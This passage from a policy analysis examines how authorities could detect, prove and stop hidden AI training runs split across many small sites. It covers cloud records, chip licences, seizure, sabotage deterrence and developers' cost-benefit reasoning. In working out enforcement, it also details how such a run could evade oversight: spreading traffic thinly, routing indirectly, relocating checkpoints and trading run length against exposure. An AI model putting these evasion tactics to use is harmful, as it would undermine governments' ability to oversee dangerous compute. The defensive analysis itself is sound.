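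The method also depends heavily on knowing the customer's true identity, because the program calculates a separate sum for each customer. If each of the five providers in the example served a different company, and all five companies secretly had the same owner, the program would produce five totals of 2.4 × 10^25 and raise no alarm. Finding a common owner has become harder in the United States. In March 2025 FinCEN, the Treasury office that collects banks' reports of suspicious transactions, exempted American companies from reporting who owns them. It has since made the exemption permanent, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*. Only about 20,000 foreign companies still have to report.

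The traffic between jobs that run at the same time has to remain visible. Seferis and Fist argue that even a thousandfold reduction, twice what DiLoCo achieved, would leave a large and regular flow, which would look odd because a training job normally has no reason to exchange data with the outside world. They also doubted that DiLoCo would scale, and the experiments they cite used models of at most about a billion parameters. Covenant-72B has since weakened their argument about scaling, but their point about visible traffic can still hold.

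They suggest setting the limit on data exchange by multiplying the size of a frontier model by the number of updates in a run, then lowering the result by a few orders of magnitude. For a model of 500 gigabytes and 100,000 updates, the product is 50,000 terabytes, and a limit a thousand times lower is 50 terabytes. Each site in Rahman's 34-site run needs a connection of less than 40 megabits a second. At that speed, a site could exchange up to about 315 terabytes in two years, which is well above the limit. But if it spread that traffic evenly over the other 33 sites, it would exchange less than 10 terabytes with each. The authority should therefore apply the limit to a job's total traffic, not to its traffic with any single other job.

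Seferis and Fist point out that the method would fail if developers could train the parts of a model almost independently and combine them at the end, because there would be hardly any traffic to find. Researchers have done this with small models, but nobody has shown that it works with frontier models.

The paper's assumption about time may also make enforcement look easier than it is. Seferis and Fist expect developers to want a finished model within about 18 months. They consider a delay to three years or more "effectively safe", because the rest of the field would have moved on. But by Rahman's calculations, the longest worthwhile run depends heavily on the pace of progress. At recent rates, a run longer than about four and a half months makes little sense, because a developer could overtake it by starting later with better hardware and methods. Under a treaty that slowed progress sharply,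 the limit rises to about two years. If the treaty stopped progress almost completely, even a model that took four years to train could be among the best in the world.

### Know-your-customer rules in 2026

The know-your-customer rules in force for cloud computing in the United States apply only in certain export cases. None appears to require a cloud company to check an American customer, or to report that customer's jobs to anyone who could add them up.

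In January 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, proposed a broader rule that would have required American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify customers' identities. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* explains that providers would also have had to report a foreign customer's transaction if it could result in a large AI model suitable for malicious cyber activity. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, which relies on a March 2025 copy of the document, lists the proposal as not enacted. The rule would have missed an American developer dividing a run among American providers, because its checks were for foreign customers.

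A narrower requirement took effect on 15 January 2026. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lets companies apply to export chips as powerful as Nvidia's H200 to China without a presumption of refusal. In return, the exporter must certify that the buyer will use "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep out unauthorised remote users, and must list any remote users from eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. Cloud companies that don't need this type of licence don't have to meet these conditions.

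The November rule on data centres abroad goes further. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that since 2009 BIS had taken the view that export controls did not cover renting out computing power. A Chinese company could therefore go to another country to rent chips it was not allowed to import. The new rule, which took effect on 19 November, requires a licence to supply advanced chips if the seller knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo, including China. According to Johnson, data centres must investigate their customers, including any indirect ownership from those countries.

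The rule's measure of "significant" is its most useful part for an authority trying to link sites. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", either at one data centre or across "linked data centers". This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. Data centres count as linked if they are networked to share resources, balance work and copy data as a unified whole.

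The law therefore already adds up computing power across sites, at least in this one setting. But the definition seems to describe a single operator's network, and it might not cover five competing providers that share a customer. The threshold is also too high to catch the smaller runs. The 34-site run would use 544 H100-equivalents, which is below the threshold even with every site counted.

Congress may strengthen the legal basis for such rules. The Remote Access Security Act would explicitly allow export controls on remote use. The House passed it on 12 January, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), and Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) described it as still moving through Congress at the end of July. Like existing rules, it addresses foreign access to American technology and would do little about a run inside the United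 States.

### Sites on ordinary internet connections

If the developer owns its chips, no cloud company has records to share. Internet providers can see how much data a building sends and where it goes, but nearly all of it is encrypted. Rahman rates this kind of monitoring as very weak against both companies and states. A site in the 34-site run needs less than 40 megabits a second, and the average American connection can download at 310 and upload at 57. The developer would have enough spare capacity to avoid sending data in a regular pattern, and it could send the data by indirect routes.

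Hidden sites would also be so rare that most alarms would be false. Even a test that wrongly flagged only one connection in 10,000 would raise about 10,000 false alarms among 100 million connections, compared with at most 34 correct ones. No such test exists, and Rahman thinks the problem favours the developer.

The authority could instead cap the speed of internet connections, so that sites could not exchange updates fast enough. Rahman's simulator gives the cheapest way to reach a single-site equivalent of 10^25 FLOP at different speeds:

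| Connection speed (megabits per second) | Sites | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,082 | $2.79 billion |
| 30 | 168 | $119 million |
| 100 | 34 | $30.7 million |
| 1,000 | 16 | $12.9 million |

A cap of 10 megabits a second would multiply the cost by about 90, putting the run beyond nearly every private developer. A cap of 30 megabits a second would only quadruple it, which a well-funded company could still pay. An effective cap would therefore have to be far below what ordinary households already use. Rahman rates caps as highly effective against companies but gives them the worst possible rating for their burden on society, and advises against them. Businesses would also need exemptions, and a developer with $900,000 worth of hardware at each site could easily afford a business connection.

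Seferis and Fist are much more hopeful about traffic because they expect cloud companies, rather than internet companies, to observe it. A cloud company knows which of its machines contain AI chips, who is renting them and how much data each job sends, while an internet company sees encrypted data leaving a building and doesn't know whether there is an AI chip inside. The two papers also assume parts of very different sizes. Seferis and Fist expect each part of a divided frontier run to be large in itself, but each of Rahman's sites performs only about 8 × 10^23 FLOP in two years, below the suggested screening limit. An authority can accept both conclusions and require traffic records from cloud companies without asking internet companies to watch everyone else.

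Internet records are more useful once investigators have found one site by other means. They can then ask a court for that site's records and look at the addresses it contacts most, which is a much smaller job than scanning a whole country. Indirect routing may still hide the other sites, but investigators can compare a list of a few dozen addresses with purchases, leases and electricity accounts.

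### Proving that sites share a model

Neither paper specifies what evidence would prove that two sites belong to the same run. Seferis and Fist's method stops at flagging a customer for inspection, and Rahman says only that entering one site can produce evidence that exposes the others. How distributed training works suggests what inspectors should look for.

The best evidence that two sites are part of the same training run is probably a matching checkpoint, a saved copy of a partly trained model from which training can resume. In methods like DiLoCo, every site begins each round with the same shared model. Models trained separately from different random starting points will practically never have the same billions of parameters, so if two sites hold identical checkpoints, they got them from a common source. Inspectors can check whether checkpoints are identical by comparing their hashes,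 without examining the models.

Thousands of people download the same free models, so the common source could be innocent, and inspectors would first have to compare the checkpoints with published ones. If inspectors arrived in the middle of a round, after the copies had drifted apart, the hashes would be completely different, and they would need to find an earlier checkpoint or measure how close the parameters still were. If each site holds only part of a model, nothing will match, but the parts should fit together into a working model. If the jobs ran one after another, the final checkpoint of each should be identical to the starting checkpoint of the next.

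Logs can show that the sites stayed in contact. If one site logged sending an update at 14:02 and another logged receiving an update with the same hash a few seconds later, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. Records from the machine that coordinates the run are even more valuable. That machine has to collect the updates and return the shared model, so its records may list sites that investigators have not yet found.

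Contracts, invoices and payments can show that one company controls all the sites, but not that the sites are training one model, since any company with 34 offices pays for all of them. Testimony can establish who planned the run and whether they knew it was illegal. But a technician who maintained two servers may know nothing about the rest, so the authority would want documents that support what witnesses say.

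The authority must also prove how large the run was. Inspectors can count the parameters in a checkpoint and take the number of tokens from the logs. Suppose that the model has 100 billion parameters and that 34 sites have together trained it on 20 trillion tokens:

Whole run: 6 × 10^11 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP

One site: 1.2 × 10^25 / 34 ≈ 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP

The whole run exceeds the European threshold, but one site's log records less than a thirtieth of the run, which is below even the draft treaty's ban threshold of 10^24. To prove the violation, the authority needs logs from most of the sites or a coordinator's record of the total. A checkpoint may also help, because training software often saves in it a count of the steps completed.

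### Keeping the evidence and clearing lawful groups

Whoever holds this evidence could delete it deliberately, and cloud companies don't keep every measurement forever. The authority should therefore order cloud companies to preserve a customer's records as soon as the summing program flags that customer, before any inspection. The paperwork for the January export rule refers to a five-year retention period for exporters' records. Keeping job and traffic records for the same period would cover a two-year run and a fairly slow investigation.

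At a privately owned site, the only people who could preserve the evidence are often those it would incriminate, so inspectors have to copy it themselves. They need to do this before anyone cuts the power, which would erase the chips' working memory. They should hash each copy in the owner's presence and give a sealed copy to a court or another neutral body, so that neither side can alter the evidence unnoticed. A copied model could be valuable or dangerous, so where possible inspectors should compare models on sealed computers at the site, as in Cankaya's scheme for checking declared work.

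Some of the groups under suspicion will have done nothing wrong. The summing program adds up consecutive jobs without checking that they worked on the same model. A laboratory that trained twenty unrelated models of 6 × 10^24 FLOP in succession would have the same total, 1.2 × 10^26, as the developer in the earlier example. Seferis and Fist accept such mistakes because only a few companies can afford frontier training, and those companies can cope with an unnecessary inspection. Under a limit of 10^24, inspectors would also visit universities and small projects like Marin.

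The laboratory could clear itself by giving the authority its logs and hashes of each job's first and last checkpoints. The jobs were separate if each began from new random weights or a published model, and none began from another's result. The authority could check a few jobs by re-running short stretches of training. Teams that had each adapted the same published model would have similar checkpoints, but no record of exchanging updates afterwards.

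A group that really is training one model across several sites has to show that the run is lawful. Three universities that each contribute 10^23 FLOP to a joint model use 3 × 10^23 FLOP in total, which the draft treaty would allow if inspectors had approved the run in advance. Participants in an open project like Covenant-72B have no common owner and may know only about their own share, so it would be simplest for the organisers to declare the whole run once. The authority could then check new alarms against its list of declared runs before sending anyone to visit a participant.

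## Interrupting the run and keeping it stopped

When the authority can show that a group of sites is training one unlawful model, it has to stop the run and prevent anyone from resuming it. Stopping a site can take minutes, but keeping the run stopped is harder because a saved copy of the model fits on a portable drive and the developer can continue training wherever it has chips.

### Ways to interrupt a run

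The options differ in who can use them, how fast they work and what they require. The speeds below are rough estimates.

| Means | Who can use it | Speed after the decision | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspending a cloud account | The cloud provider, by its own choice or under an order | Minutes to hours | Rented chips and the right customer account |
| Court order and seizure | Police or regulators at home | Days or weeks to prepare, hours to carry out | An address and enough evidence for a court |
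| Cutting the power | Inspectors or the operator of a supervised facility | Seconds to minutes | Prior agreement and someone on site |
| Withholding chip licences | Whoever issues the licences | Days to weeks | Chips that stop without a licence |
| Sabotage | A rival state | Unpredictable | Knowledge of the sites and willingness to risk retaliation |

The easiest way to interrupt a run is for the cloud provider to suspend the developer's account. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 ways of controlling AI through its hardware, from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Cloud suspension is rated "currently deployable" because providers already cut off customers who break their rules. But a customer can move to a provider in another country, and no provider can suspend a developer that owns its chips. If a developer has divided a run among five providers,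 all five have to act together.

A bipartisan US bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow down or shut down their most powerful models. *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* (James, 2026) reports that the bill covers models that cost at least $100 million to train and sets fines of up to $20 million a day. The bill might not cover a hidden run at 10^25 FLOP, since the hardware for Rahman's 34-site version costs about $31 million. The government would also have to identify the developer before it could send an order.

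Seizure stops the work and removes the hardware. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* lists it, along with fines, as a "reactive" measure for use when preventive controls have failed. Police need a warrant for each domestic address and another government's help for sites abroad.

In a supervised facility, inspectors can cut the power if the agreement allows it. This works within seconds but leaves the chips and stored checkpoints in place, so the operator can resume when the power returns. A hidden site has no inspectors. A court could order the electricity company to disconnect it, but a 16-chip site may share its supply with an office or a block of flats.

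### Chip licences that expire

With offline licensing, a chip stops working unless its owner regularly obtains a new licence to use it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* compares these licences to temporary passwords, each of which unlocks a set amount of computation. Petrie (2024) worked out the simplest version in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*. A manufacturer could add this version by updating the chip's firmware, the built-in software that controls the chip.

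Each licence is a small file containing the identity of one chip, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. The regulator signs the file with a secret key. The chip then follows these steps:

1. When it starts up, it checks that its firmware is genuine and looks in its memory for a licence.
2. It checks that the licence is for this chip, that the licence number is higher than any it has used before, and that the signature is the regulator's.
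3. If it finds no valid licence, it refuses to compute and asks for one.
4. If it finds one, it permanently records the licence number and adds the allowance to a meter.
5. The meter counts down as the chip works. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence.

The system is "offline" because the chip never has to contact the regulator. Its owner can apply for a licence by email and load the file by hand. The regulator stops the chip by issuing no more licences, and the owner can't prevent this by disconnecting from the internet.

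This would be especially useful against hidden sites. If inspectors found chips missing from a registered address, the regulator could stop licensing those chips without knowing where they had gone. The other means in the table all require finding the site or the customer's account first.

How quickly the chips stop depends on the size of the allowance. Petrie's sample licence allows 10^15 cycles, which an H100 would use in about a week. An owner could save up licences to prepare for a cut-off, so Petrie suggests that chips should prove they have used their old licences before the regulator issues more. Very short licences may be impractical, because a chip may be able to securely record only tens or hundreds of them. If it could record 100 and worked for five years, each licence would have to last at least 18 days.

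No AI chip on the market is known to work this way, so the roughly 20 million already in use run without licences. Petrie found that the H100 appears to have the necessary features, including protection against reloading old firmware. He thought in 2024 that manufacturers might be able to update existing chips within a year. Chips without those features would need different hardware. Even on an H100, the update works only if someone installs it, and the owner of a hidden site has good reason not to. Petrie suggests requiring the update by law, or making it a condition of the warranty and of future purchases. A company that wanted more chips might then comply, but one that already had enough would have less to lose by refusing.

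A firmware lock is also vulnerable to physical tampering, although Petrie expected this to be expensive and hard to repeat on thousands of chips. That difficulty offers less protection against a run that needs only 544 chips. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), a later paper by Petrie, proposes building thousands of separate "security blocks" into each new chip. Each block checks for a current licence and controls a function the chip needs. A block takes fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take fewer than 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100.

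Ansari puts these off-switches in the second-lowest category, for ideas that are technically plausible but have no working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and that enough of the chips would come into use after another four years. If work had started when Ansari's paper came out in April 2026, the chips would become widespread between late 2031 and 2034.

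Governments may reject the idea long before then, because whoever issues the licences could shut down another country's data centres. Ansari considers this political objection more serious than the technical ones. Petrie suggests that a licence could require signatures from, say, two-thirds of a group of regulators. Petrie meant this to make a stolen key useless, but it would also prevent any single government from cutting off a rival's chips.

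### Why closing a few sites barely slows a run

In conventional training, every copy of the model waits for all the others at each step, so one broken chip can halt the whole run. An authority that closed one site would at least force the developer to stop and reorganise. Newer methods remove this weakness.

The clearest evidence comes from *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a Google DeepMind and Google Research paper on keeping very large, lawful runs going when hardware fails. If each chip fails once a year on average, a cluster of 1.2 million chips has a failure about every 26 seconds.

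The team divides the chips into groups called learners. Each learner has a complete copy of the model and trains it on its own share of the data without waiting for the others. A central synchroniser collects the changes piece by piece, combines them, and sends back the result. If a learner drops out, the synchroniser excludes it from the average and continues. When the learner returns, it copies the current state from a healthy learner and rejoins.

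The team measured "goodput", the share of the cluster's time that goes into useful training. In simulations with 1.2 million chips, goodput was 88% with eight learners and 93% with 16. Conventional training reached 58% when it could drop failed sections and continue with the rest, and 27% when it couldn't. (*Decoupled DiLoCo*, DeepMind's own summary (Douillard, 2026), compares the 88% only with the 27%.) The failures hardly affected the model's quality. A 5-billion-parameter model averaged 69.8% on text tests after training with simulated failures, against 70.1% after conventional training without any.

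The team also used the method to train a model with 12 billion parameters on eight learners in different parts of the United States, at about the same speed as in a single data centre. In a separate test, they added learners partway through a run and later removed them. Using 16 learners instead of four for part of the run shortened it by 38%, with no clear loss of quality. A developer using such a method could therefore replace closed sites without restarting the run.

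These experiments differ from a hidden run under attack in several ways. The team used at most 16 learners, and the 12-billion-parameter run had connections of 2 to 5 gigabits a second, at least 20 times faster than the broadband in Rahman's main estimates. The simulated failures were also random and temporary, whereas an authority would permanently close the most important sites. But the central result probably still applies, because a synchroniser that can continue without a broken site can also continue without one that the police have closed.

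Suppose a run on 100 sites is due to take twelve months, and the authority closes 10 sites halfway through. If the speed falls in proportion, the remaining six months of work take 6 / 0.9 ≈ 6.7 months, so the run finishes about 20 days late. In general, if R is the time left and f is the fraction of sites closed,

delay = R × f / (1 − f)

Closing 50 sites would delay this run by six months, and closing 90 by four and a half years. Rahman puts the limit for a worthwhile run under a strict treaty at two years. To push this run past that limit, the authority would have to close about two-thirds of the sites at the halfway point.

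The formula assumes that the developer doesn't replace the sites it loses. Hardware costs about $900,000 per site, so equipping ten new sites would cost around $9 million. The formula may also overstate the delay, because less work is wasted when fewer copies of the model are averaged.

The authority would delay the run more if each copy of the model were split across sites. If each copy needed two sites, closing 10 of the 100 at random would disable about 19% of the copies. The run would then finish about 43 days late, unless the developer paired up the sites that had lost their partners.

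Closing a few sites every month isn't enough unless the authority works fast. Suppose the authority starts halfway through the run and the developer doesn't replace any sites. At five closures a month, the run still finishes, about 50 days late. At ten a month, the last site closes before the run finishes, but by then the developer has done 87.5% of the planned training, and the unfinished model may be nearly as good as the one the developer wanted.

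### Securing checkpoints and chips together

If every site holds a full copy of the model, the authority could close 99 of the 100 sites halfway through a twelve-month run and the developer would still have the partly trained model. The remaining site would need 50 years to finish the run alone, because it would have to do six months of work for 100 sites. But if the developer found another 100 sites, it could load the checkpoint onto them and finish in six months instead of starting over.

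The authority therefore has to secure both the checkpoints and the chips. A developer left with even one checkpoint can resume on new hardware with half a year's progress intact, and one left with its chips can start over the next day even if every checkpoint is destroyed. Seized chips should stay in custody or go to a declared facility, because they may otherwise end up in another hidden run.

Checkpoints are much harder to account for than chips. A model with 100 billion parameters takes up about 200 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. According to *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, a new participant needs data about three times the size of the model to join smoothly, or 600 gigabytes here. At 100 megabits a second, a site could send that much in about 13 hours. The inspection delays allowed under the chemical weapons treaty would leave plenty of time to move a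 copy elsewhere.

The authority can never be sure that it has found every copy of the checkpoints. It can search the logs for when the software saved checkpoints and where it sent them, and question the people who had access. It should also keep its own sealed copy to compare with later models, in case someone resumes the run.

All this favours acting at every known site on the same day. The first raid warns the developer, who can then move checkpoints, chips and people from the sites that remain. It may even be worth waiting to find more sites. Suppose the authority knows of 40 of the 100 sites at the halfway point. Closing them immediately delays the run by four months. If it waits two months and finds 90, closing those delays the run by three years, although the developer has gained two more months of training. Waiting is a bad idea if the run is nearly finished or investigators have stopped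 finding new sites.

Investigators should first reach the site with the coordinating machine, because without it the copies of the model at the other sites diverge. In Google's design, this machine runs on ordinary processors, so a registry of AI chips wouldn't include it. Seizing it gives investigators a list of the other sites but doesn't end the run, because the developer can set up another ordinary computer and restart from a checkpoint.

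### Runs with no coordinator

A fully decentralised run would have no coordinating machine to seize. Kryś and colleagues explain that if one participant's machine fails, the others reorganise and continue, and a replacement gets its instructions and the current model from its neighbours. Some people who work on decentralised AI have acknowledged this "no off-switch" problem, but Kryś and colleagues found no clear solution.

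The authority would have to act against participants one by one, and the arithmetic for closing sites would be the same as before, except that strangers could keep joining. But because the network accepts anyone, investigators could join too and learn which machines theirs exchanged data with. Many participants would have no stake in the model beyond a small payment or an interest in the project, so a public warning might persuade some of them to leave. A chip licence would work as well here as anywhere else, since it acts on the chip regardless of who is in charge.

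Most existing projects are easier to stop than this because they still depend on an organiser. An authority could stop a run like Covenant-72B by dealing with the organisers and a few dozen server owners. It would have to act before the run ended, because developers are also working on ways to use finished models over decentralised networks.

### Interrupting the wrong run

An authority that acts on suspicion will sometimes stop lawful work. In the earlier example of 10,000 monitored servers, suspending every server that set off an alarm would stop 10 that were secretly training, but it would also interrupt 306 that were doing lawful work.

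A short suspension does limited damage to a lawful training run. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, a cluster of 10,000 costs around $310 million. If the chips last five years, each idle day wastes about $170,000 of their value, and a week wastes $1.2 million. The company also loses time to its competitors. But it can resume from its latest checkpoint, as a violator could, which limits the harm from a mistaken suspension.

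Suspending inference does harm sooner than suspending training, because customers lose service immediately and some of them may be hospitals or emergency services. Seizing equipment is worse still, because courts can take months to return it.

The authority can compare these costs with the benefit of stopping a real violation. Let p be the probability that its suspicion is correct, B the benefit of stopping an unlawful run, and C the cost of interrupting a lawful one. Acting makes sense if pB is greater than (1 − p)C, which means that

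p > C / (B + C)

If a mistaken interruption does a tenth as much harm as a correct one does good, the authority should act when it is more than about 9% sure that the interruption is correct. If the harm and the good are equal, it should be more than 50% sure. It could therefore suspend an account for a few hours on fairly weak evidence, if it lets the customer save a checkpoint under supervision. It should have much better evidence before it seizes anything.

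### Sabotage without an agreement

A government that suspects a rival state of training a dangerous model can't send police, and can send inspectors only under an agreement. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the government would threaten sabotage instead. The paper calls the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

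The argument assumes that a state with sole control of superintelligence could overpower every other state, perhaps even those with nuclear weapons. Its rivals couldn't rely on promises of restraint, and they would also be in danger if the state lost control of the system. They would therefore rather disable the project than let it succeed. They would start with covert means such as cyberattacks and, in the extreme case, use military force. Because each state expects this, none should make an open bid for dominance.

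Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to make this stand-off more stable. States would tell one another which projects they would not tolerate and how their responses would escalate. They would put data centres far from cities, so that an attack on them needn't kill civilians, and would gradually agree on ways to verify what the others were doing.

Jason Ross Arnold objects in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that rivals can't see enough for deterrence to work. Counting chips and data centres may miss advances in methods. In January 2025, for example, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that had cost far less to develop than its American competitors. A breakthrough could also come faster than spies can report it, and work spread over many laboratories and sites is harder to follow. Closer spying might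 provoke a crisis, since a state that watches a rival's project can also steal from it.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence and find that it lacks most of the conditions deterrence needs. A missile launch is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually and no single step clearly calls for an attack. An attack might also fail, because the rival could rebuild or move the training to other facilities. The threat to attack may not be believable either. In 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so China might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war.

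In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that many of these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. In their view, deterrence doesn't need exact limits. The United States has never specified which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down its power grid. They do propose one limit, on AI systems that carry out AI research entirely by themselves, and say that most projections give rivals months or years to respond after such research begins. They also argue that threats can help even if they fail to deter, because protecting a project against sabotage diverts money and effort from research.

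Hendrycks and Khoja's reply is persuasive about exact limits but much less so about hidden runs. They accept that poor visibility could drive states towards "early or miscalculated escalation", and they propose more transparency and verification. For a hidden run, that largely means relying on the cooperation that MAIM was supposed to do without. They also say that AI projects are vulnerable because the most advanced ones need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in huge, hot buildings, but a run split among small sites has no such building. Arnold notes that *Superintelligence Strategy* leaves less centralised development to AI-assisted verification in the "far future", using tools that nobody has built yet.

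The arithmetic for closing sites also applies to sabotaging them. A state that knew of 10 sites out of 100 could disable those 10 and delay the run by about 20 days. But it would reveal what it knew and give its rival a reason to retaliate.

A mistaken attack could do far more harm than a wrongful seizure at home. Arnold imagines American officials who see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is close to superintelligence, when China is only preparing a national cloud service. If they ordered an attack, China might strike back, and neither government could undo the damage by returning the equipment. Missing a real project could also be disastrous if the premise about dominance is right, which puts pressure on each side to attack before it is sure. Even an attack on a real project could start a war, so the 50% rule for equal harms and benefits would be too lenient here.

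## How the risk of being caught changes what developers attempt

Raids and sabotage come late and can hit the wrong target, so an authority would much prefer that the developer never started. Whether the developer starts depends on what it expects to gain, what the run costs, how likely the authority is to stop the run, and what the developer would lose if caught.

### The developer's calculation

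Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, proposed that people break the law when they expect to gain more from it than from using their time and money in other ways. For a hidden training run, let G be the value of the finished model, beyond what the developer could have earned lawfully. K is the cost of the run, P is the chance that the authority stops it before it finishes, and L is the further loss if that happens, such as fines, prison and lost customers. If the developer pays K at the start and cares only about the average result, it will attempt the run when

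(1 − P)G − K − PL > 0

The authority therefore deters it when

P > (G − K) / (G + L)

The 34-site run uses $31 million of hardware, and this example assumes that being caught costs a further $50 million. If the model is worth $100 million, a 46% chance of being stopped is enough to deter the developer. If it is worth $1 billion, the chance has to exceed 92%. These values are invented, but they show why the same level of enforcement can deter a small company but not a rich one. A government that expects a model to decide a contest with a rival may value the model so highly that only near-certain detection would deter it.

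Current fines add little to L. At a 56% chance of being stopped, the developer with the billion-dollar model would need to lose about $740 million more before it gave up, and California's maximum penalty is $1 million. But developers also have little to gain from hiding a run, because today's laws don't ban it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual condition for this kind of rule: a firm complies if compliance costs less than the chance of detection multiplied by the fine and other losses. Splitting a 10^25 run adds about $20 million to hardware costs, probably more than the paperwork would cost, so most developers would comply even without monitoring.

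A higher chance of being caught deters developers more than a harsher penalty. In Becker's basic case, an offender who is indifferent to risk responds equally to a 10% rise in the chance of conviction and a 10% rise in the punishment. People who enjoy risk respond more to the chance, and people who dislike it respond more to the punishment. But a developer whose hidden run is caught in time also loses the model. In the billion-dollar example, raising P by a tenth, from 56% to about 62%, lowers the expected return by $59 million, while raising the penalty by a tenth lowers it by less than $3 million. In *Deterrence*, Nagin also concluded from research on crime that the certainty of being caught deters more than the severity of the punishment, though that research may not apply to companies and governments.

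### Exposure by site and by month

Nobody knows the real value of P for a hidden run. To see how it might behave, suppose that each site has a 0.1% chance per month of exposing the run, whether through an informant, an inspection or an accident. With k sites and a run of T months,

P = 1 − 0.999^(kT)

| Sites | Months | Site-months | Chance of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 24 | 816 | 56% |
| 34 | 12 | 408 | 34% |
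| 170 | 24 | 4,080 | 98% |

The last row shows the run that MIRI's proposed memory limit would require. The limit adds only about $15 million to the cost, but in this example it raises the chance of exposure enough to deter even the developer whose model is worth $1 billion. The result depends heavily on the assumed 0.1% monthly chance of exposure at each site. If a state could keep that to 0.01%, the total chance of exposure over 24 months would fall to 8% with 34 sites and 34% with 170.

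Exposure also has to come early enough for the authority to act. If the authority needs six months to trace the other sites, exposure must come in the first 18 months of a two-year run, which lowers the chance of stopping the 34-site run from 56% to 46%. If it needs two years, as the Megaspeed investigation did, the developer will have finished the model before being identified, though it may still face punishment.

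In this simple version, a developer gains nothing by choosing a short run with many sites over a long run with few, because twice as many sites for half as long gives the same number of site-months. Some other risks grow with time regardless of the number of sites, such as the risk that someone at headquarters talks or that a foreign intelligence service gets in, and these favour a short run. Others arise once for each site, when the developer buys the equipment, signs a lease and hires a technician, and these favour a long run with few sites.

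Suppose that each new site adds a one-off risk of 0.5%. The next table gives the total chance of exposure for the same 816 site-months, with a risk to the whole operation of either 1% or 5% a month:

| Length of run | Sites | Exposure at 1% a month | Exposure at 5% a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 136 | 79% | 84% |
| 12 months | 68 | 72% | 83% |
| 24 months | 34 | 71% | 89% |

If each month of training carries a 1% risk of detection, the two-year run is slightly safer for the developer than the others. At 5%, it is the riskiest, and a cautious developer would use more sites for less time. An authority that improves its intelligence work should therefore expect more purchases and leases per run, and should watch those more closely too. The table makes short runs look better than they are, because it ignores the efficiency a developer loses by averaging more copies of the model.

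Rahman describes the same opposing pressures and expects that some developers, including those training the most capable models, would choose long runs. Rahman also says that even six-month runs would exceed the relevant thresholds "by wide margins". That is too strong for the 34-site run, which in six months would reach a single-site equivalent of about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. This is over the draft treaty's ban, but the run would be well under the European threshold even if all its raw compute were counted.

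### The longest useful run

There is also a limit to how long a run is worth continuing, because a rival can start later with better equipment and overtake it. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, worked out the limit for a developer that wants the best possible model by a fixed date. Starting earlier gives it more time to train, and starting later gives it better chips, better methods and a bigger budget. If these together improve what a month of training can achieve at a rate g per year, a run that starts T years before the deadline achieves an amount proportional to

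T × e^(−gT)

This is largest when T = 1/g. Splitting g into hardware, software and investment gives

T = 1 / (gH + gS + gI)

Each rate is the natural logarithm of a yearly growth factor, so a threefold improvement counts as ln 3, or about 1.10. Rahman uses these figures:

| | Today | Under a strict agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power per dollar | × 1.37 (gH = 0.315) | × 1.06 (0.058) |
| Efficiency of training methods | × 3 (gS = 1.099) | × 1.5 (0.405) |
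| Spending on the largest runs | × 3.5 (gI = 1.253) | × 1.03 (0.030) |
| Sum of the rates | 2.666 | 0.493 |
| Longest useful run | 4.5 months | 740 days |

The right-hand column comes from correspondence with Scher and colleagues, whose treaty aims to stop progress completely. Rahman assumes the treaty would only slow progress.

The bound is a rough guide to how long a hidden run might last. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run* found that researchers don't generally plan their runs this way, though it still described the upper bounds as plausible. A developer with a fixed budget has no reason to wait for more money, and without gI today's limit rises from 4.5 months to 8.5. Adding new chips during the run also extends the limit. Using their 2022 growth rates, Sevilla and colleagues got 10.2 months with such additions and 6.5 without. Renting shortens the limit, because a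 customer can wait until shortly before its deadline and then briefly rent many more chips. Investigators with access to cloud records should therefore expect short, large jobs.

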